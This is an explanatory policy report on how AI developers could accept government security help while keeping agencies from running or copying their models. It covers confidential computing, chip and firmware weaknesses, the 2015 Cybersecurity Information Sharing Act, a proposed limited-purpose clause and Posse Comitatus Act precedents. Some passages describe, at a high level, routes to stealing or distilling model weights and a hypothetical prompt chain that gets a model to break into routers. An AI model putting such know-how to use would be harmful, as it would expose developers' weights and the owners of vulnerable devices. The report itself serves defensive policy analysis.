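A module like this could let an agency guard the hardware, or even own the building, without being able to read the weights. But the model would still answer questions from anyone authorized to use it, so someone could copy its abilities through distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detail in each answer, adding a little random noise and looking for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider the problem unsolved for many uses.

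They also raise the question of who creates, holds and replaces the module's keys. In confidential computing today, the hardware manufacturer does this by default. Whoever sets up a firewall would have to decide who does it before the device is built, because an agency with the keys could get around much of the device's protection.

### How far the tools had come by 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now sell some form of confidential computing that can run a model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's service runs a language model inside a sealed virtual machine and publishes the list of approved models and software. The paper describes this approach as "becoming operationally feasible." The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers NVIDIA's system the most mature of those aimed at AI.

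The leading developers have been more cautious about their own progress. In its summary of the report with Pattern Labs, Anthropic wrote that it was still "researching and building" this technology, and gave the security of model weights as one reason to adopt it. Gekker and colleagues describe joint work between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, but they see a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. They report that the industry has no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers, and that most of the work covers running models rather than training them. In a forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, one person guessed that there was about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch confidential services by mid-2027.

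Protection against the most capable states is further away. The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from March 2026, lists several gaps in current chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor, so the AI chip can't enforce it independently. Current products also can't stop an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data. Researchers have proposed making the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or only in bundles already checked for leaks. The draft leaves open whether either approach would work for training and research as well as for answering questions.

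Changes to chips take years because manufacturers have to design security features in before production starts. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the group behind the draft said the field was not on track to have SL5 available as an option. The group wants developers to have that option by 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues think a complete secure weight module is probably several years from production, and cite leading firms' estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone.

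RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower goal, securing buildings that only run finished models. It proposes dividing these buildings into strictly separated parts and using data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND believes developers could build them now with proven technology. They would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people could enter, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that changes its models every week couldn't easily do its research in one.

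### When the helper controls the hardware

Most of these tools are weak against physical attacks, which matters more for a firewall than for ordinary security. Manufacturers designed commercial confidential computing mainly to stop hackers and cloud administrators who work through software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend toward products that lose very little speed, even where that meant giving up resistance to physical attacks. Researchers have published physical attacks that defeated some of this hardware. A foreign spy would have to get into the building to try one, but an agency that runs the building already has access and can work undisturbed.

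Control of a chip's firmware, its built-in software, is just as serious. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would have AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, because anyone who can change the firmware can switch off the memory isolation, the attestation and the encrypted data paths. The requirement stops an outsider from installing a modified version, but not an agency that persuades or orders the manufacturer to sign one. With that version installed, the key server might still receive a report that everything was normal.

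Hardware altered at the factory could bypass every later safeguard. To guard against foreign tampering, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests using government resources if they are available, including a Pentagon program for trusted chip suppliers and encryption equipment that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than commercial products. This makes sense against a foreign intelligence service, but it could also mean that an agency chooses or approves the equipment meant to keep that agency out.

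The same standard contains a partial remedy. It requires links between buildings to use two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. A developer could use one device approved by the NSA and another that the agency had no part in making or choosing. Anyone trying to read the traffic would then need a flaw in both. Doing the same for AI chips would be much harder, because few companies make them and a chip has to read the weights to run the model.

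A firewall can make misuse require a deliberate attack, which more people would have to know about and which would be hard to pass off as routine security work. No arrangement by a private company will reliably stop its own government's best hackers if they are determined to break the rules, and an agency willing to plant a hidden flaw in a chip would probably ignore a firewall. But the precautions are still useful, because officials who would take advantage of access they already have are probably much more common than officials who would order a secret attack on an American company.

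### How well the separation works for each kind of help

Threat intelligence allows strong separation, since the agency only passes on warnings. Incident reports from a developer to the agency can carry more risk, since they might include passwords or a map of the network. Gekker and colleagues want channels that let companies report incidents without revealing the details of their models. A developer's staff can also remove anything sensitive before they send a report.

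Vetting also allows strong technical separation, because reading someone's file doesn't give an investigator access to that person's account. But according to Gekker and colleagues, government investigations also look at substance use and mental health treatment, and the findings could give an agency leverage over someone with permission to run the model. Requiring two people for each sensitive operation helps, since the agency would then have to pressure both of them.

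Site guards are well separated from the model while they stay outside the machine rooms, but only partly separated inside them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the most sensitive areas, and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance. If government guards stay outside or follow the same rules, encrypted drives and the presence of a second person make theft difficult. A guard who could be alone with the machines might try a physical attack.

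Supply-chain checks allow partial separation if the agency only inspects. It could take a sample of chips, X-ray them, test whether they reject unsigned firmware, and never return them for use. Other chips from the same batch would go straight to the developer. This method could miss a flaw in an individual chip, but it gives the agency no chance to plant one during the inspection. If the agency supplies the chips or influences their firmware, the separation depends entirely on the agency's promise to maintain it.

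Network monitoring can be strongly separated from use of the model if the agency sees only encrypted traffic or a summary of where data went and how much was sent. A data diode could send this information to the agency without letting the agency send commands back. The separation is only partial if the monitoring equipment can read the traffic, because passwords and the model's answers may pass through it. Spotting a careful intruder may sometimes require reading the traffic, in which case the developer's own staff could do so and pass on anything suspicious to the agency.

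Test attacks allow partial separation, because testers can target a worthless file instead of the weights but still learn a way in. Until the developer fixes the flaw, the agency knows a working route to the real weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest, as an example, giving developers two weeks to fix urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by a new test. In the meantime, the developer could close the route temporarily or move the weights, though either might interrupt its work.

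Tests of what a model can do have a more promising solution. In a protocol from *Attestable Audits* (2025), a developer sends its encrypted model into a sealed area, where an auditor's program runs test questions on it. The hardware then signs the result together with fingerprints of the model and the program. An agency could get its answer this way without a copy of the weights or open-ended access to the model. The auditor's program handles the unencrypted weights, so someone else has to check that it can't send them out inside the result. The protocol is a research design, and it would restrict an agency that wanted to explore a model freely.

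During an intrusion, separation is partial if the developer's staff operate the systems while agency experts advise them. If the experts take over as administrators, which a frightened company may well invite them to do, separation depends mostly on a promise not to run the model. Confidential computing complicates the response because it stops defenders as well as intruders from looking inside the sealed area, which Gekker and colleagues list among the obstacles to its wider use. A developer should therefore practice investigating without opening the sealed area, and decide in advance who could approve opening it.

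When an agency controls both the building and the machines that host a model, little currently keeps it from running the model except its own promise and whatever law backs that promise. Encryption, attestation and keys held elsewhere would make misuse harder, but none of them reliably protects today's chips from a skilled owner with unlimited time. Developers could achieve partial separation by renting government land while keeping their own locks, staff and hardware. *CloakLM* (2026) also points out that companies serving many users run their models on rented chips in shared data centers spread over many places. A government site might therefore be only one of several hosts. Secure weight modules may eventually let a developer put a model in someone else's building without having to trust the owner.

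## Writing a rule that limits access to security purposes

The law that backs an agency's promise not to run a model has to be a limited-purpose rule, meaning that it gives officials access or information but lets them use it only for stated purposes. Congress wrote such a rule in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had information about hackers that the government needed but had reason to worry that officials would use it for other purposes. The Act is a good template for an AI rule, and it has been in force long enough to have a track record.

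### What the 2015 Act allows

The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government. The U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* chapter (2018) defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a software flaw, a way around a security control, or the harm an attack has done. A defensive measure is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules.

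Model weights don't fit either definition. An indicator can include a description of what thieves took, but describing the theft doesn't require the stolen files. If an AI developer warned the government about an intruder, the Act's limits would apply to the warning but not to an official who gained access to the model while helping to remove the intruder.

The current text of the U.S. Code lets federal agencies keep, disclose and use the shared information "solely for" the purposes on a closed list:

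- a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or a flaw
- identifying a threat, its source, or a security flaw
- responding to or preventing a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism
- responding to, investigating or prosecuting a serious threat to a child
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from those threats of death, injury or economic harm, along with fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

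A separate sentence bans every use that is not on the list. Without it, an agency could argue that the list only gives examples.

The last three items go well beyond hacking, and they drew much of the opposition to the bill in 2015. Senator Ron Wyden, who cast the only vote against it in the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it a surveillance bill by another name. Critics feared that police would get information this way without the warrant they would otherwise need. The sponsors removed an exception for serious violent felonies before the Senate passed the bill, but kept most of the others. Some of them have a good justification, since few people would want an official who learns of a planned murder to ignore it.

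### The Act's other protections

Agencies may not use shared information to regulate or take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they can still use it to inform general cybersecurity rules. Without this protection, a company that reported a break-in might be giving its regulator evidence against itself.

The Act also gives agencies no power to demand information, to withhold their own warnings from companies that don't share, or to make a grant or contract depend on sharing. A similar provision for AI would stop an agency from offering threat intelligence in return for early access to a model. But the Act's provision limits only what the Act permits, so agencies can still demand information under other laws.

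Both companies and agencies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat before they share an indicator. The duty covers only information they know to be personal at the time, which makes it easy to comply with and fairly weak. Agencies must also limit how long they keep indicators that contain personal information.

The Act's remedies are its weakest part, because neither companies nor individuals get a right to sue an agency that uses the information for a forbidden purpose. The Act does require agencies to be able to audit their use of the information, to have sanctions for officials who knowingly and willfully break the rules, and to have a procedure for notifying Americans whose personal details they wrongly shared. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from inside, report to Congress every two years.

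### Two gaps that would matter for AI

The definition of a cybersecurity purpose covers protecting any information system, including systems unrelated to the company that shared the information. This breadth makes sense for warnings about hackers, which are more useful the more people act on them, but it would permit too much if applied to a model. An agency with access to a developer's unreleased model could run it for weeks to find flaws in the government's own networks, and every query would serve a cybersecurity purpose.

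The Act also states that nothing in it affects "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities." An intelligence agency that learned of a software flaw from a company might argue that this clause lets it exploit the flaw abroad, although exploiting flaws isn't on the list of permitted uses. The company could answer that the ban on unlisted uses is more specific, and that another provision denies agencies any new authority to use the information for unlisted purposes. The company's reading seems better, but the agency's own lawyers would probably decide the question in secret.

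Congress reused the Act's wording in a later provision on reports of cyber incidents. That provision, the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, lets agencies use the reports "solely for" listed purposes, starting with a cybersecurity purpose. Legislators writing an AI rule would probably start from the same text, so they would need to close these gaps deliberately.

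### What the inspectors general found

The inspectors' reports contain much more about whether agencies and companies share information than about whether anyone misuses it. The most detailed figures are in the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025). They cover the free automated system that the cybersecurity agency CISA runs under the Act.

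| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The volume of shared material depended heavily on a few large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after one federal participant stopped sharing, and it recovered in 2024 mainly because one private company joined. That company supplied 89 percent of the material in the public collection.

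These figures don't show that companies distrusted the limits on use. The Record reported that the same inspector general, in an earlier review, blamed the decline partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. The automated system is also only one channel. Its volume fell by more than 90 percent in 2021 and 2022, but Government Executive (2024) reported that the inspectors' joint review of those years found that sharing within the government had improved, although some agencies still met obstacles.

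Compliance reviews have been mostly favorable. DHS OIG concluded that CISA had met the Act's requirements in 2023 and 2024, and Department of Energy OIG's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026), judging by its title, reached a similar conclusion. The Defense Department did worse in an earlier review. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the department's inspector general found that four of its components, including the NSA and US Cyber Command, had taken substantial steps but had not fully implemented the Act. Cyber Command was one of two components that had no agency-level procedures for sharing.

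The evidence on misuse is weaker. CISA officials told DHS OIG that sharing had harmed nobody's privacy and that they had received no complaints about personal details left in the data. DHS OIG also reported the officials' own account of whether the agency had used other agencies' information appropriately. Its auditors checked a sample of 34 unclassified indicators themselves, but only for correct classification and prompt sharing. So the good record may mean that the rule works, or that few people looked for violations. Officials also have less reason to misuse a list of suspicious internet addresses than a powerful model, so a rule that worked for the list might fail for the model.

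### A law with an expiry date

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, the first time during the government shutdown of October 2025. The latest in a series of short extensions moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

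A longer renewal has support in both parties. Section 1706 of the defense bill that the House passed would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk. It would also define AI and require the government to maintain the ability to offer voluntary technical assistance to those who use the shared information for cybersecurity. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep the section. The Senate had not begun debating its own defense bill by then, because a vote to take it up had failed 50 to 46 in July. Congress was due to return from its election recess the week of November 9, about a month before the Act expired.

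The main obstacle to a long renewal of the law is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants any long renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency, since both are called CISA. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing under the short extensions, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. Daniel also wants new definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks on AI models.

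This suggests two lessons for an AI rule. First, the limits should outlast the permission. The Act's provisions continue to apply to information that agencies obtained before it expired. A similar provision for AI would keep an agency from waiting for a law to lapse and then using whatever it had kept.

Second, technical assistance needs its own limits. The Act's list of permitted uses covers information that someone provides to the government, but it doesn't clearly cover what officials see for themselves while working on a company's network. If Congress adds assistance without extending the list, officials could gain deeper access with weaker limits on how they use what they see.

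### The access clause in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 goes further than the 2015 Act because it invites developers to give officials access to the model itself. Under section 3(b)(ii), as printed in the Federal Register, this access can last up to 30 days before release and is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, "use, and nondisclosure." Only the word "use" in this clause could limit what officials do with a model. The order doesn't define "appropriate," list permitted purposes or ban other uses.

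A developer couldn't rely on the order in court either, because Section 5 says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Section 5 also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. A later president could also revoke the order. President Biden's main order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

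National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued three days after the order, makes a clear purpose rule more urgent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the NSA and other agencies to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. It also directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Neither aim is improper, but officials told to pursue both will be tempted to use security access as a convenient way to get the models.

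The unpublished framework contains the details of the order's access rules, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would receive them. What the public knows about the conditions comes mainly from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with White House meetings that day. According to them, the review period would work like this:

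- There would be limits on which employees could access the models.
- The models would stay in high-security environments.
- Detailed logs would record who accessed them.
- Officials from several parts of the government would take part in the review.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which would shorten any head start the government gained.

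These are sensible precautions against theft, and the logs could help an investigator later. But the account doesn't specify whose employees face the limits or whether the secure sites belong to the government or the developers. If the sites are the government's, an agency might hold a copy of the weights. None of the reported conditions covers what officials may use a model for. A log of names would show that an analyst had opened the model, but not whether the analyst was testing it or using it to plan an operation. The framework may well contain stricter terms that haven't leaked. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the US government.

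### A model clause for AI weights

A clause for AI could borrow the closed list and the ban on other uses from the 2015 Act, and tighten the parts that would not work for a model. In plain words, with illustrative time limits, it might read as follows.

1. This clause covers everything an agency gets by helping to protect a model, including weights, keys, passwords, access to a running model, test results and the model's answers.
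2. The agency may use these things solely to protect this model and the systems that hold it. It may also use what it learns about attackers to warn and protect others.
3. Every other use is forbidden. In particular, the agency may not run the model for its own work, copy or retrain it, pass access to another agency, or use its security role to delay a release or choose who gets the model.
4. If the agency learns of a flaw in anyone's software, it must tell the developer and whoever can fix the flaw within seven days, and it may not exploit the flaw.
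5. The agency may report a crime that it comes across only if the crime is an attack on the model, a misuse of the model by the developer's own people, or a specific threat to someone's life. It may not use its access to search for more evidence.
6. The agency must return or destroy what it holds within 30 days of finishing the work. All of these limits continue if the law that allowed the work expires.
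7. The agency may not make its help, or any contract, depend on wider access.
8. A general power to gather intelligence or enforce the law does not override this clause. Only an act of Congress that names the clause can do so.
9. An independent body receives a record of every access and its purpose. Officials who knowingly break the clause lose their access and face penalties, and the developer can ask a court to stop a forbidden use.

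The second item closes the largest gap in the 2015 Act by allowing access only to secure one model, rather than for cybersecurity in general. It still lets an agency that finds hackers in a developer's network warn a hospital about the same hackers. The eighth item deals with the exception for intelligence activities, and the ninth adds the right to sue that the Act lacks. That right would be hard to exercise when much of the evidence is classified, so the independent record matters more in practice than the right to sue.

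Only Congress could enact the whole clause. Until it does, a developer could ask for similar terms in a written agreement before giving anyone access. The order's reference to "use" requirements allows for such terms. An agreement couldn't override an agency's powers under other laws, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill might hesitate to enforce it. But the agreement would at least state the permitted purposes.

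### When the agency finds evidence of a crime

Suppose officials monitoring a developer's network for intruders see an employee sending files to a foreign buyer. The clause lets them report it because it is an attack on the model. The 2015 Act would also allow the report, under its exceptions for espionage and trade secrets.

Suppose that officials reading records of a test attack notice that one of the developer's customers seems to be hiding income from the tax authorities. The clause forbids them to pass this information on, because tax evasion isn't an attack on the model and doesn't threaten anyone's life. The 2015 Act doesn't list tax crimes either, although an aggressive lawyer might argue that a large fraud counts as "serious economic harm." The model clause leaves that phrase out because it could cover almost anything, including the release of a competitor's product.

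Limiting which crimes officials can report protects some criminals, but less than it seems to, because the developer can still report its customer and investigators can still seek a warrant based on other evidence. If officials could report every crime they saw, a security team would become a source of leads for every police force in the country. Developers would then have good reason to keep the team away from their systems, and might lose the help they need against foreign spies.

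Crimes by the developer's own executives need different treatment, because the company can't be trusted to report them. If officials find that a chief executive has secretly removed a model's safeguards to help with a fraud, the fifth item lets them tell a prosecutor. They still couldn't run the model to gather more evidence. The prosecutor would have to ask a judge for the records, as in any other investigation.

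### When the agency wants to keep what it found

Suppose agency staff testing an unreleased model discover a series of prompts that gets it to break into a widely used type of router. The flaw in the router and the method of finding it are both valuable to an intelligence agency. The staff want to keep both and say nothing to the developer.

Under the executive order, the answer depends on the unpublished requirements, and nobody could sue the agency under the order itself. The 2015 Act would help only in part. If the developer reported the flaw to the government, the report would be an indicator and the Act's limits on use would apply. The model's ability to find such flaws is not an indicator, so the Act does not limit its use.

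Under the model clause, the staff would have to report the flaw within seven days and hand the prompts to the developer. They couldn't run the model against other routers or keep copies of the test records after the work ended. If the agency thinks the capability is important for national security, it can buy access to the model under an ordinary contract or ask Congress for an exception. Both routes take longer, and the manufacturer may fix the router in the meantime. This disadvantages the agency but makes everyone else who owns the router safer.

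The clause can't make the staff forget what they learned. A skilled tester who has seen one successful method could probably recreate much of it with another model, and no auditor could prove where the idea came from. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the tests narrow and having its own staff run the model. The clause can be much stricter about weights, prompts and records, because an inspector can check whether the agency still has them.

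## What the Posse Comitatus Act shows about separating support from direct use

The 2015 Act and the model clause mainly restrict the purposes for which officials may act, while the Posse Comitatus Act, a US law from 1878, restricts the kinds of work soldiers may do. Soldiers may help the police in many ways, but they may not do police work themselves, even for a good purpose. A firewall needs a similar line between helping a developer protect a model and running the model, and Americans have almost 150 years of experience with the line in the Posse Comitatus Act.

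### What the Act forbids

The U.S. Code's current *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* makes it a crime to willfully use any part of those five services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws." The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force only in December 2021, although Defense Department rules already applied the same limits to the Navy and the Marine Corps.

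The Act arose partly from a bad motive. After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South, and in the 1876 election they stood near polling places in three states so that former slaves could vote. Southern Democrats wanted to keep the troops from coming back. William Kimmel, the Act's sponsor in the House, also made a better argument, that a president could use soldiers to provoke resistance and then use the resistance as an excuse to rule by force. Both motives matter for a firewall. Kimmel was right about the danger, but the separation also harmed Black Southerners, whose voting rights went largely unenforced for decades once the troops were gone.

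The Act covers the National Guard, the part-time force that each state maintains, when the Guard is in federal service. It doesn't cover Guard members under state command or the Coast Guard, according to the Oregon Legislature's *The Posse Comitatus Act* (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* reports that courts have also applied the Act to civilian employees of the armed forces. It might therefore cover staff of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. But this would give an AI developer little protection, because an analyst who used a stolen copy of its model to plan a spying operation wouldn't be enforcing any law. The military also doesn't violate the Act when it acts for a military purpose.

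### The exceptions

The Act allows any exception that the Constitution or Congress has "expressly authorized." Most are narrow, such as those that let soldiers remove trespassers from national parks and help enforce quarantines. San Diego State University's *Posse Comitatus Act, 1878* lists others for drug operations and for emergencies involving nuclear material or chemical and biological weapons.

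The broadest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes with roots in the 1790s. It lets the president send troops to enforce the law in three situations:

- A state's legislature or governor asks for help against an insurrection.
- The president determines that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- The president determines that violence or conspiracy is depriving people of their constitutional rights and that the state can't or won't protect them.

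President Eisenhower used these powers in 1957 to enforce court orders that desegregated schools in Little Rock, Arkansas, so the exception has done some good. But unless a state asks for help, the president who wants to send troops also decides whether the conditions for sending them exist. The 1792 version required a judge to certify first that the courts could not cope, but Congress dropped that requirement within a few years. The effect of a similar exception in an AI law would depend heavily on who could declare that the exception applied.

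### What soldiers may lend and teach

Congress spelled out the permitted help in companion statutes, now sections 271 to 284 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, most of which date from 1981 or later. The military may give police information that it collects in its normal operations. It may also lend them equipment and buildings, train and advise them, and provide people to maintain and operate some of the equipment. Section 275 limits this help by requiring the defense secretary to issue regulations that keep soldiers from directly taking part in a search, a seizure, an arrest or anything similar, unless another law authorizes it.

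Most of this scheme translates well to AI.

| Military help to police | Status | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information from normal operations | Permitted | Warning the developer about foreign hackers |
| Training and advice | Permitted | Teaching security staff, advising them during an intrusion |
| Lending equipment and buildings | Permitted | Lending detection tools or a guarded site |
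| Search, seizure and arrest | Barred unless another law allows it | Querying, copying or retraining the model, or setting its tasks |

The comparison fails for lending. When the Army lends the police a truck, the police control it, but an agency that lends a developer a building keeps control of the building. An AI law would therefore have to treat a guarded site as a form of access.

### Three tests from Wounded Knee

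Neither the Act nor the companion statutes specify how much help amounts to direct participation. Courts worked out most of the answer in cases that followed the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, where members and supporters of the American Indian Movement held the village for 71 days. The FBI agents and US marshals who surrounded the village used armored vehicles on loan from the military, and Army officers advised them. Prosecutors later charged some of the occupiers with interfering with officers lawfully doing their jobs. The defendants argued that the officers weren't acting lawfully, because the military's role in the siege violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

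Several trial judges heard this argument. They disagreed about the result and applied three different tests. Courts still use all three, and the military breaks the law if it fails any one. Suppose an agency sends an engineer to help an AI developer keep foreign hackers out.

One question is whether the military's role was active or passive. In a later case, the court considered it passive for the Navy to house and transport a prisoner in FBI custody. The engineer's role would be passive if she reviewed the login system or explained how a group of hackers works, and active if she sent the model a request on her agency's behalf. Her role is harder to classify if she stands behind an employee and dictates the requests. One of the Wounded Knee judges counted advice as passive, and by that standard her role might count as passive too, even though her agency would be choosing the model's tasks.

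Another test is whether military activity pervades the police operation. A single Army investigator's work with a sheriff's office on a drug case did not meet this test. A government engineer's two weeks of work repairing one of a developer's servers wouldn't meet it either. The work of forty engineers who held most of the administrator accounts and attended every meeting about a release probably would, even if none of them ever touched the model. The test is useful because it can detect a developer's growing dependence on an agency when no single act looks wrong. But it measures the amount of involvement, so it could miss a single engineer who has the right password and copies a model.

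The remaining test is whether citizens faced military power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory," meaning power that controls what they do, forbids it or forces them to act. The engineer would fail this test if she ordered the company to hold back a release or cut off a customer, but would pass if the company were truly free to ignore her. That freedom is hard to judge when, as Leicht argued about early access, an agency can delay a release just by taking longer over its evaluation. The test would also miss the central danger, which is an engineer secretly running a model, because doing so doesn't force anyone to do anything.

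### A search that nobody could see

The case closest to AI is *United States v. Dreyer*, in which the military did its part on a computer. In 2011 Steve Logan, an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), searched from an office in Georgia for computers in Washington state that were sharing child pornography. NCIS is a mostly civilian agency that investigates crimes connected with the Navy and the Marine Corps. Logan's software covered everyone in the state who used a particular file-sharing network, whether or not they had any link to the military.

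He found illegal files on the computer of Michael Dreyer, a civilian. A check showed that Dreyer had no current military connection. NCIS passed the findings to the local police anyway, who used them to get a search warrant. Prosecutors then won a conviction.

Dreyer appealed, and in 2014 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Logan had violated the limits on military law enforcement. Courts seldom throw out evidence for this reason, but the panel did so because it thought such a broad search called for a strong deterrent. A larger group of the court's judges reheard the case in 2015 and agreed that Logan had broken the rules, which they applied to NCIS through the companion statutes and Defense Department regulations. But they allowed the evidence because they thought the violation came from confusion inside the agency about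 what the rules required, and that the government should have a chance to correct itself.

The full court's approach is defensible, since suppressing the evidence could have freed a guilty man because of an investigator's mistake. But it meant the agency faced little penalty for the violation. The way the violation came to light is even more discouraging for an AI firewall. People in Washington state couldn't have noticed that a Navy agent was searching their computers. Dreyer learned of it because prosecutors had to explain in court where their evidence came from. An agency that ran a model for its own intelligence work would rarely have to give a defendant that kind of explanation.

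### Who enforces the Act

Prosecutors have rarely used the Act. When the Congressional Research Service updated its study in 2018, it knew of only "a handful" of prosecutions in the 140 years since Congress passed the law. One likely reason is that the Justice Department would have to charge people for following orders from its own branch of government.

Private lawsuits do little to enforce the Act, which gives nobody a right to sue for damages. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence or dismiss charges, but rarely succeeds. People who merely suspect that the military is watching them have even less chance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that citizens challenging the Army's surveillance of civilians couldn't sue because they hadn't shown a specific injury. A company that suspected an agency of running its model might have the same difficulty.

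The remaining safeguard is the military's own habit of obeying the Act, which seemed to be enough until recently. According to the Congressional Research Service, compliance is ordinarily the result of "military self-restraint."

### Los Angeles and the word "protection"

On June 7, 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump took command of members of the California National Guard over the governor's objection. About 4,000 of them and 700 Marines were soon on duty there. He didn't invoke the Insurrection Act. California sued, and after a three-day trial Judge Charles Breyer ruled on September 2 that the administration had willfully violated the Posse Comitatus Act. His findings, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), are probably the most detailed account of how officials can get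 around a rule separating support from direct use.

Training slides for the troops listed twelve police functions they must not perform. An instruction from the top of the Defense Department, at first only spoken, then allowed four of the twelve: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. Officials claimed that the president's constitutional power to protect federal property, staff and functions created an exception.

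Three days after the president's order, an Army representative emailed other agencies to tell them to write "protection" instead of "security," and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance," when they requested troops. If an agency couldn't describe a task as protection, the Army couldn't do it. The agencies changed their wording, and soldiers went along on about three-quarters of the immigration service's enforcement operations in the area through mid-July. In one drug operation, more than 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, over 300 soldiers supported about 200 agents, although there was no specific threat.

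The administration's legal argument had some basis, because the government has to be able to protect its own staff and Supreme Court decisions from the 1890s contain broad language about using the army to do it. Breyer replied that the Act accepts only express exceptions, and that an implied power to protect federal functions would let troops accompany any tax collector or workplace inspector. He found no violation in guarding federal buildings, or in a Marine's brief detention of a man who tried to enter one. His order applied only to California and let the remaining 300 soldiers stay. He described it as little more than an instruction to follow the original training slides.

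Breyer also rejected the claim that only federal prosecutors can enforce the Act, because that would leave the executive branch to enforce the Act against itself. He let California sue because policing is traditionally a state power, and soldiers who did police work were intruding on it. He didn't accept the state's economic losses, or the fear and tension among its residents, as grounds for the suit.

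The government appealed, and Breyer's ruling was still on hold in December 2025, according to the Governor of California (2025). No court appears to have decided the appeal since.

### The later rulings on the National Guard

The courts considered separately whether the president could take command of the Guard. He had relied on a little-used statute that lets him do so when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws." In June 2025 a Ninth Circuit panel said that judges owed his decision great deference. Another panel relied on that ruling in a case about a deployment to Portland, Oregon. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that this panel also relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false.

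The Supreme Court took a stricter view on December 23, when it refused to let the president send Guard troops into Illinois against the governor's wishes. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the standing military. On that reading, the statute applies only where regular soldiers could legally enforce the law, and the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids them to do that. The majority wrote that the government had not identified any authority that would let the military enforce the law in Illinois, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025). In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked why the president's inherent power to protect federal officers and property was not enough. The decision was preliminary, but the administration soon gave up its fight to keep the California troops, and a court order returned them to the governor's control on December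 31, according to Bloomberg Government's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control* (2025).

On October 23, 2026, the panel that had first sided with the president ruled against him, two to one. It found that his claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles fell outside "a range of honest judgment." The dissenting judge thought the court shouldn't have ruled at all, because the administration had wanted to drop its appeal, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. The decision binds later Ninth Circuit panels, but a deployment in Washington, D.C., continues under a different law, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*.

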